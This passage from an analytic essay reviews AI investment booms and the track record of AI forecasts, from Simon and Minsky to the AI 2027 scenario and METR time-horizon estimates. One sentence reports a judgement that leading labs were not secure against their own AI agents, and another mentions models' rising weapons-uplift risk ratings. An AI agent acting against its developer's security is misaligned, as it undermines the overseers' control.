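The current boom has far more paying customers than either of the earlier ones. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to its chief financial officer. Todd writes that Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, which is an annualised growth rate of 81 times. He doubts this can continue, because there isn't enough compute to serve so many customers.

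More recent figures are less reliable. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion in August, and Axios, also citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion at the end of September. Either OpenAI's revenue grew very fast between the two reports or they used different measures.

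Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures that Tom's Hardware reported. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. If all $725 billion went on equipment that lasted five years, it would cost $145 billion a year, before electricity or staff. The two leading AI companies had a combined revenue of about $105 billion a year, using the lower figure for OpenAI. The comparison is rough, since not all the spending is for AI and the four companies have many other customers, but it suggests that AI revenue must keep growing quickly to justify the spending.

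Use of AI is spreading faster than its measurable benefits. In US Census data, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* finds that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion are expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies that report any effect on earnings has stayed at 37%. This could be an ordinary delay while companies reorganise their work, or many of them could be buying products they will later stop using, as happened with expert systems.

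### Are two downturns evidence about a third?

| | 1956–1974 | 1980–1987 | 2012 to the present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Mostly the American military | Large companies, investors and governments | Technology companies' profits, investors, borrowing and customers |
| Paying users | Very few | Companies with narrow, valuable problems, and AI developers buying Lisp machines | Consumers, programmers and companies in most industries |
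| Main limit | The combinatorial explosion and weak computers | Writing and maintaining rules by hand | Compute, and reliability on long or unfamiliar tasks |
| What ended it, or could | Disappointing results and new conditions on military research | Maintenance costs, cheaper general-purpose computers and DARPA's cuts | Revenue that falls short of spending, a loss of investor confidence, or shortages of chips and power |

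A forecast of another AI downturn based only on the first two booms shouldn't carry much weight, because it depends heavily on how one decade is classified. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for making predictions from little evidence, adds one to the number of times something has happened and divides by two more than the number of times it could have happened. If both booms ended in downturns, the probability that a third will too is (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 75%. If Haigh is right that there was no general downturn in the 1970s, only one of the two did, and the probability falls to 50%.

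A better reason to take the history seriously is that both booms went wrong in a similar way. A program did something impressive on a narrow problem, and sponsors paid for much broader versions before anyone knew whether the method would extend to them. Adding the extra knowledge took far more work than the demonstration had suggested. XCON was one of the successes, yet its builder needed twice as many rules for the special cases as for the basic task. Today's agents also do well on well-defined tasks, but their performance on long, open-ended projects is much less certain.

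Funding is also concentrated again, as it was when ARPA could damage the leading AI laboratories by changing its policy. Four companies now account for a very large share of spending on data centres. If two of them decided they had built enough, chip makers and AI companies would be affected within months.

The causes of the earlier downturns, however, apply only partly to deep learning. Neither the first AI programs nor expert systems had a general method that kept improving as people added computing power and data. Deep learning has improved this way for over a decade, although each further gain takes a larger multiple of compute. One language model can also write code, translate and answer medical questions, while an expert-system company had to start almost from nothing with every new customer. The Lisp machine makers had lost their market, but in 2026 customers have been competing for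 scarce chips. That demand is only modestly reassuring, because companies that order chips during a shortage may receive them after demand has slowed.

The Lisp machine collapse may be the most useful precedent, because progress caused it. If cheap models can match the best ones from a year earlier, customers may stop paying high prices, and a company that borrowed to build data centres could fail even as AI kept improving. This history seems to be better evidence that some AI companies will lose a lot of money than that the technology will stall.

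However, a loss of funding today would probably slow research more than it did after 1987. Researchers in the 1990s could keep working on neural networks with a university salary and an ordinary computer, and even AlexNet needed only two graphics cards at about $500 each. Testing an idea at the frontier now may require hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of compute.

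## How early predictions by AI researchers turned out

Since the 1970s, AI researchers have had a reputation for promising too much. This reputation rests largely on predictions that a few of them made between 1957 and 1970, most of which failed. Computers did become better than people at chess, but about thirty years later than predicted. None of the predictions that general human-level intelligence would arrive by 2023 or earlier came true.

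### Single feats

Herbert Simon made four predictions for the next ten years in a 1957 talk that he wrote with Allen Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) reprints them from the version published in 1958. Simon acknowledged in the talk that the predictions rested on a handful of programs, including the Logic Theorist, one that played a fair game of checkers, and one at the University of Illinois that composed music.

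The table also includes Alan Turing's 1950 prediction about a test in which a questioner tries to tell a person from a machine through typed conversation.

| Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion (Simon and Newell) | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem (Simon and Newell) | 1967 | Missed. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, which a person had posed |
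| Critics will accept a computer's music as having real aesthetic value (Simon and Newell) | 1967 | No agreed test |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about them (Simon and Newell) | 1967 | Wrong |
| A machine will fool questioners 30% of the time (Turing) | 2000 | Missed, but language models had done it by 2025 |

In an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That is too generous, because the chess prediction took 40 years to come true instead of ten. Forty years is most of a researcher's career, so the forecast would have been a poor basis for planning one.

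People who doubted that a computer would ever beat the best human chess player were also wrong. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts in 1984 could not agree whether it would ever happen. Deep Blue did it 13 years later.

Chess mattered so much to many AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s because they believed that great play depended on principles behind all intelligent behaviour, and that a program that mastered the game would reveal them. This account comes from a history by Feigenbaum and McCorduck, quoted in Muehlhauser (2016), a review of old AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and could only play chess.

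### General intelligence

Simon's most quoted prediction was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, though many accounts give 1965. Muehlhauser doubts Simon meant general human-level intelligence, because Simon went on to say that people would keep some jobs, including work in rough physical surroundings and face-to-face service.

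This reading seems too charitable. Simon was applying comparative advantage, the economic idea that people keep the jobs where machines outperform them least, even if machines could do every job. His claim about what machines would be able to do was as broad as it sounds, and it was wrong.

Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved "within a generation". A bolder prediction often attributed to him may not be his. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, which would then educate itself to genius level in a few months. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article's author, Brad Darrach, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and a researcher who had helped him said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or out of context.

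I. J. Good kept changing his date for the intelligence explosion. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain, which could design a better one, was about 20 years away. In 1962 he chose 1978. In 1965 he was more cautious, saying only that an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built by the end of the century, but by 1970 he expected one around 1994. His 1959, 1962 and 1970 predictions were for 16 to 24 years ahead.

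Later forecasters relied more on trends in computing. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast human-level machine intelligence for 2010, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*. He estimated that the brain did about ten trillion calculations a second and extended the trend in computing power to that level. The fastest supercomputers reached that speed soon after 2000, but human-level intelligence did not follow.

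*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) argues that people are fairly good at predicting "grind", the steady work that makes chips faster every year, but very bad at predicting when new ideas will come. Extending a hardware trend to forecast AI therefore works only if AI needs no further ideas. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though unlikely, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone was 2.9 million times as fast as an IBM 704.

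Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass a Turing test by 2029.

| Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Life*, 1970: average human intelligence (Minsky denied saying it) | 1973–1978 | Missed |
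| Good, 1962: an intelligence explosion | 1978 | Missed |
| Simon, 1960 or 1965: machines can do any human work | 1980 or 1985 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967: AI substantially solved within a generation | About 1997 | Missed |
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | 2000 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988: human-level AI from faster computers | 2010 | The hardware came early, the intelligence did not |
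| Hall, 2011: AI replaces scientists and other thinking professions | 2021 | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993: the means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Missed, on most readings |
| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Not yet due |

Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 has not yet passed. The test in Kurzweil's bet is harder to pass than Turing's original test, because the judges interview each candidate for two hours instead of five minutes.

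### The sceptics

The best-known early sceptic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he divided intelligent activity into four types and argued that only two could be programmed. He thought the other two relied on human abilities such as tolerating ambiguity, and that progress on them would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, whose only existing prototype was the brain.

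Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's paper to be weak but was impressed by it. He thinks Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus was wrong about digital computers, because language models run on them and handle ambiguity well. His defenders can reply that the computers are running neural networks, which borrow loosely from the brain and work very differently from the programs he attacked.

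His record on chess is also mixed. A 1966 magazine article, reprinted in Afflictor's *No Computer Developed In The Intervening Years Has Failed To Play A Stupid Game*, explains the argument that human players notice parts of the board that look interesting, whereas a computer can only count out alternative moves. Deep Blue won largely by counting out moves, so intuition turned out to be unnecessary.

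According to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Dreyfus claimed in 1965 that no computer could yet play a decent game of chess. This was accurate, since a ten-year-old had just beaten the leading program. The anthropology blog CASTAC says instead that he believed a computer could not beat even a child, and then lost to a program at MIT. He did lose, but critics had turned his description of computers at the time into a foolish prediction.

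| Sceptical claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Shannon, 1963: no spectacular results from neural networks in the next decade or two | 1973–1983 | Right |
| Dreyfus, 1965: some kinds of intelligence need a different sort of computer | None | Wrong about the hardware |
| David Levy, a chess master, 1968: no program will beat him within ten years | 1978 | Right |
| Minsky and Seymour Papert, 1969: adding layers to perceptrons will probably lead nowhere | None | Wrong |
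| James Lighthill, 1972: recognising many speakers is feasible only for tiny vocabularies | None | Wrong by 1976 |
| Lighthill, 1972: a general-purpose program is as remote as ever | None | Right for decades |
| Gary Marcus, 2022: deep learning is hitting a wall | None | Models have improved greatly, but are still unreliable on some tasks |

The sceptics who set a deadline did well. Levy won his bet by beating the program CHESS 4.7 in 1978, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. Shannon, the founder of information theory, made an exception to his prediction in case neurophysiology made a breakthrough. Both predicted that something would not happen soon, which is a safer claim than that it will never happen or that a method has no future.

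The prediction by Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is hard to score because he didn't say how much progress would prove him wrong. He argued that larger networks alone would not produce reliable reasoning. Many of the gains since then have come from reinforcement learning and from giving models tools, so he can claim to have been partly right. But anyone who took his title literally would have badly underestimated progress over the next four years.

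### Larger collections of predictions

To look beyond the famous examples, Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen had already failed, and these had put it about as far ahead as the others had.

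Armstrong and Sotala's paper is best known for its claim that experts and non-experts make nearly identical predictions, but that claim came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column thought to identify experts recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority. Moravec, Kurzweil and Good were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

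Armstrong then grouped the predictions by the forecaster's field. People working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) placed 54% of their predictions 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The samples are small, but they suggest that predictions cluster around 20 years more among people who already take human-level AI seriously than among AI researchers in general.

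The research group AI Impacts also cleaned the data for its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, removing duplicates, survey results and some other doubtful entries and adding a few predictions, which left 65. Forecasters before and after 2000 put human-level AI about equally far ahead, which suggests that the predicted date gets later as time passes. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of each other.

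All six predictions from before 1980 were for less than 30 years ahead, which was the median for the whole collection. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of this would be (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%.

### How memorable quotations distort the record

Muehlhauser agrees that the earliest forecasts were too optimistic, but finds that this optimism was narrower and ended sooner than people often say. It peaked between 1956 and 1973. The collection has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992, two of them Moravec's. The excitement of the 1980s was mainly about commercial expert systems. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn their colleagues against inflated expectations.

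Even at the peak of optimism, Simon and Minsky may not have been typical. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, while 42% correctly thought it would take more than 50, a forecast that few people quote.

People who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to write about it. Suppose that 20 of 100 researchers expect it within 20 years and 80 expect it later. If half of the first group but only one in twenty of the second publish a date, readers will find ten early predictions and four late ones. After 20 years, all ten early predictions may have failed, and it will be too soon to judge the late ones. The field will look too optimistic, even though most researchers expected human-level AI to take longer.

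AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* compares public statements with surveys and estimates very roughly that the bias toward publishing shorter predictions makes the median predicted date less than a decade too early. People who compile predictions can add to the bias. An early version of the database counted Kurzweil's side of his bet with Kapor as a prediction but left out Kapor's.

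Optimists are also more likely to enter the field. The median AGI researcher predicts that human-level AI will arrive about two decades sooner than the median researcher elsewhere in AI does. AI Impacts thinks self-selection could explain much of this gap, but cannot rule out that AGI researchers know more about the subject.

The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser finds that about 70% of the 65 forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, from a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, or from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

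Predicted dates for human-level AI also can't prove correct until it exists, so until then every date that passes adds a failure to the record, even if the forecaster's judgement was good. Someone who in 1965 gave it a one-in-four chance of arriving by 1985 would look wrong today, but that estimate may have been reasonable. The unbroken run of failures is therefore weak evidence against any new forecast.

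Simon and Minsky based their predictions on a few impressive programs and had no measurements of how quickly programs were improving. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous artificial intelligence predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh study five well-known cases and conclude that experts are generally overconfident and that forecasts from models are better than expert judgement. Forecasters now have years of data on what AI systems can do, which is an advantage over forecasters in 1957. Moravec had good data on the speed of computers, but he also needed to know how much intelligence that speed would produce.

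## How surveys, tournaments and scenarios have scored since 2016

Most early predictions about AI were single dates given in talks and essays. Since 2016, researchers have also asked groups of people for numbers and probabilities on precisely worded questions. Enough of the outcomes are now known to compare them with the forecasts.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, launched a contest to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares their forecasts for June 2022 with the results.

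| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, school to postgraduate) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The size of the MATH error depends heavily on timing, because Google's Minerva model, which scored 50.3%, appeared on the day the forecasts fell due. A day earlier the best score was about 7%, and the forecasters would have been slightly too optimistic. They still badly underestimated progress over the next few years, since they expected a score just above 50% in 2025.

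Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express. But Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a separate team with a good record, to forecast the 2026 MATH score without that limit. The actual 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

Forecasts for the next year were more accurate. In Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), his own forecasts for June 2023 did well, with the results at the 41st percentile of his predicted range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5%, even though Steinhardt had calculated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2%.

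The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was a larger test, with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI or another relevant field, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on general forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to the AI results that occurred.

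| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these four questions were independent, the superforecasters' answers implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 of getting all four results, and the experts' answers implied about 1 in 500. But better language models help with all four. If the results always rose and fell together, the superforecasters' probability for the full set could have been as high as 2.3%, and the experts' 8.6%. Those would still be poor forecasts, but the four misses would look much more like one shared mistake than four separate ones.

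Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy, individual participants did not beat a simple formula that continued the existing trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the formula either.

By 2025 some forecasters had become much better at predicting benchmark scores. The AI Digest, a project that explains AI developments, collected forecasts from 421 people for the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

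| Benchmark | Score when forecasting began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

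These people were not typical of AI researchers. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to be able to do every job by 2030. They may have predicted 2025 well because they expected fast progress and progress was fast. But within the group, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later.

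Forecasts for 2026 have again tended to be too low. Cotra, who finished third among the 421, forecast METR's time horizons on 14 January. Within weeks, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her numbers were much too conservative. That judgement may have been premature, given how uncertain METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes similar trouble judging her prediction that AI could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The prediction first seemed plainly wrong, but the evidence was more ambiguous when she checked.

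Superforecasters also guessed too low. gentic.news (2026), citing a social media post, reports that in early May they expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3 to 4 hours by the end of the year, and that Claude Mythos reached that range the same month. But Anthropic had announced Mythos in April, so the forecasters had mainly misjudged an existing model rather than underestimated progress over the following seven months.

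The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its newer panel is substantially underestimating progress. The accurate forecasts for 2025, which came from one group, therefore don't show that experts in general have corrected their mistake.

### Why dates for human-level AI are hard to compare

AI Impacts asks researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2047 in the 2023 survey and by 2042 in a later one. Researchers in general have moved their dates closer, unlike the earlier forecasters whose dates stayed about 20 years ahead.

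A small change in wording shifts the forecast far more than the five years between the last two surveys. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the answer was 2116. That is 69 years later than the date for every task, even though occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Respondents may imagine a laboratory demonstration when they read "task" and a working hospital when they read "occupation".

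The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also produced a forecast that is easy to misread. In spring 2026 its experts gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in non-physical jobs. That date assumes such AI arrives before 2100, which they thought 80% likely. Together, the two answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, so the date at which the chance reaches 50% must be later.

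Forecast dates can also move later while AI is improving quickly. In 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, the Metaculus community expected "weakly general" AI around 2026. By July 2026 its median forecast was August 2028. To qualify, a single system has to meet several conditions, including passing a version of the Turing test and learning an old Atari game from a limited amount of play. Companies have little reason to build or test for that combination, so the delay is weaker evidence about general progress than the question's name suggests.

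### How *AI 2027* has held up

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over all coding at a leading company in early 2027, speeds up research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Compounding is central to the scenario, but most of the predictions whose dates have passed describe the period before compounding becomes strong.

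The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the pace of events with the pace in the group's scenario. For example, in the scenario a leading AI company reaches a value of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario's publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, or at about a third of the predicted pace.

| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
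|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, the AI Futures Project put the pace at about 65% of the scenario's. It averaged across categories so that compute, which accounted for seven of the 15 predictions and was mostly on schedule, wouldn't dominate the grade. Averaging the 15 results individually would have given 75%, and their median was 84%.

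Even a single prediction can get two different scores. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model behind the scenario. The group's original graph contained an error, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as the curve it showed. Readers who relied on that graph would reasonably use the lower number.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. It had also dropped some old predictions, including a SWE-bench prediction that had gone badly, and separated its estimates for public and internal AI, so the increase doesn't show that AI had sped up since the first grading.

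Many of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 were accurate. As it predicted, personal assistants that could order food or book trips attracted few users, while coding agents spread quickly. Its descriptions of mid-2026 were less accurate. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects and makes chips for them a priority, but the AI Futures Project saw no sign of this. The scenario also described the leading American company as secure against major criminal hackers and its own insiders. The AI Futures Project judged that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had reached that level, partly because they weren't secure against their own AI agents. These mistakes were mainly about how governments and companies would respond to AI, though the scenario was about right that Chinese models would be some six months behind.

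Outsiders disagree about whether AI progress is ahead of or behind the scenario because they measure different things. Mowshowitz considers METR's finding of doubled progress at Anthropic to be several months ahead of the scenario. Naam finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI's performance on real research tasks at OpenAI and Google is far below what the scenario implies, and that the gap is growing.

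A model that follows the scenario's pace reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's highest measurement is 3.1 hours, from April. Reaching 120 hours by December would take more than five doublings, one about every six weeks. METR's current tests couldn't confirm a 120-hour horizon, because their longest task is 30 hours.

The group also moved its expected dates later during 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved them earlier again, because coding agents had improved faster than the group expected. Forecasters should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, but the track record of an earlier forecast can't be credited to the latest one.

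### Money, jobs and public concern

Critics often say that forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory are too bold. In a famous example from 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ and train radiologists.

Revenue doesn't fit this pattern. The AI Digest's forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's old starting figure of $4.7 billion for 2024. Epoch AI puts 2024 revenue at about $6.4 billion, though tripling that would still have given only $19.2 billion.

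Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the opposite mistake in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. According to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, AI revenue was well below the roughly $100 billion a year he had sketched. The scorecard also says he was wrong to predict that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead over open models. His best-known forecast, that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, was still unresolved.

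Forecasters more clearly overestimated public concern. The AI Digest's median forecaster expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Public attention was also the largest error in the August grading of *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project suspects it chose a poor measure, since AI seems to be a much bigger topic than a year earlier. People can worry about AI and still name the cost of living as the most important problem.

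Forecasters also underestimated the danger that AI models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI rated its models on this danger under its safety rules at the time. The AI Digest's median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the rating would rise from medium to high during 2025, and it did. Many had doubted that a model could give much practical help to people with only basic training.

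Forecasters have overestimated the practical effects of other technologies too. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. New technology often depends on factories, regulations and customers, which trends in technical performance don't measure.

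### Forecasts of the speed-up itself

The forecasts most relevant to compounding are about whether AI will speed up AI progress, but few people have made any that are precise enough to score. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot study, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration. This meant that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

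The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%. When asked to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters raised their median estimate to 18%, close to the experts', which barely changed, at 20.5%. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts surveyed thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. With so few participants, one person's answer could easily change a median.

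The threefold threshold is easier to reach than it sounds because progress was slower in the starting period. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year after. A company that doubled the later rate would gain 31 points a year, or 3.7 times the earlier rate. If effective compute grows in proportion to points on the index, Anthropic could meet the threshold by keeping up its present pace for two years. The comparison is rough because the index's data begin only in late 2021 and METR defined the question in terms of models' economic value. But it shows that the question could resolve positively with much less help from AI than "threefold" suggests, since people had already caused much of the acceleration by inventing reasoning models.

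Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic is well above this range, at 1.9 times on the company's index. Mowshowitz adds that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. At face value, both underestimated compounding, but METR's figure is for one company and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. Greenblatt's range could still prove nearly right if it refers to the industry average over the whole year.

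An earlier argument also looks doubtful now. *AIs will greatly change research engineering within AI* predicted that AI able to do self-contained, eight-hour engineering tasks would probably not speed up progress enough to bring later milestones much closer. It expected such AI to have an 80% horizon of about three hours on METR's tasks, which Mythos Preview reached in April 2026. METR's doubling suggests that the period in which AI helps only a little may have been short, though it doesn't directly contradict the prediction, because it is for October and Anthropic had better models by then.

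In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt has since raised the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. According to Redwood Research, he had also said that if AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, he would cut his median time until an "automated coder" from four years to about 1.3. (An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.) Cotra's calculation from METR's report implies a gain of at least that size, so anyone who accepts both that calculation and Greenblatt's reasoning should expect automated coding by around early 2028.

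The AI Futures Project's simplest model makes a similar forecast from the uplift that AI gives programmers. It assumes that the gain above 1 grows exponentially:

months until automated coding = doubling time × log₂((final uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a current uplift of 2, a final uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Reaching the final uplift would then take 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, until spring 2028. If the uplift in August was 1.2, it would take 33 months. With an uplift of 2 and the doubling time of about 3.5 months that the group derives from surveys of Anthropic's staff, it would take 15 months.

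Kokotajlo's forecast implies an uplift of about 2.4-fold by the end of October, whereas Cotra estimates that the uplift at Anthropic is perhaps tenfold, and for all research labour, not only coding. Either the forecast was already much too low or Cotra's estimate is much too high. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt calls his account a scenario forecast for the present, which is apt given how much informed people disagree about the current uplift.

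*AI 2027* has the same problem. It predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will be speeding up progress in AI software by a factor of 1.9. In August the AI Futures Project judged this measure to be further behind schedule than most others, partly because the Project had lowered its estimate of the speedup in 2025. Three months later, METR's report implied that Anthropic had already reached a factor of 1.9. The scenario's most important prediction about compounding could therefore be late, on time or early, depending on whose estimate is right.

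### How many questions the pattern rests on

People often say that forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated AI's real-world effects. The table counts the benchmark forecasts from the three projects that published comparable results.

| Forecasts | Too low | About right | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind for June 2022 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hypermind for June 2023 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
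| Tournament of 2022 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| AI Digest for 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 3 | 2 |

These 15 forecasts cover only 11 benchmarks, because MATH and MMLU each appear three times. If we count each benchmark once, by its most common result, forecasts were too low on seven, about right on two and too high on two. If errors in either direction were equally likely, at least seven of the nine clear errors would be underestimates about 9% of the time. This is moderate evidence of a bias, and it would be weaker if we accounted for better language models raising many of the scores together.

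The forecasters weren't independent either. At least one person took part in both the Hypermind contest and the tournament, and a tournament participant cited Steinhardt's results as a warning against underestimating progress. An earlier set of questions, commissioned by Open Philanthropy in 2019, ran on both Hypermind and Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyses those questions. In 2021, Eli Lifland forecast scores on the MATH benchmark. He also helped write *AI 2027* and commented on Epoch AI's review of the 2025 survey.

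The other half of the pattern has less support. One revenue forecast was too low, another was about right and a third was too high. The two errors about public concern may both come from the same unsuitable question. The forecasts about China's policy and company security each concern a single event, and the climate forecasts aren't about AI. There is reasonable evidence that people expect governments and the public to react to AI sooner than they do, but not that people overestimate its economic effects in general.

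Larger collections of forecasts don't settle this. The State of AI Report, which grades its own yearly predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 from 2018 to 2025. This success rate of about half is hard to interpret without knowing how bold the predictions were, and a miss can mean that progress was either faster or slower than predicted. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, written in 2021 about the years up to 2026, has a good reputation. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. Neither the reputation nor this judgement is a numerical score, and the blog's writer, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*.

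### Steady trends and changes of trend

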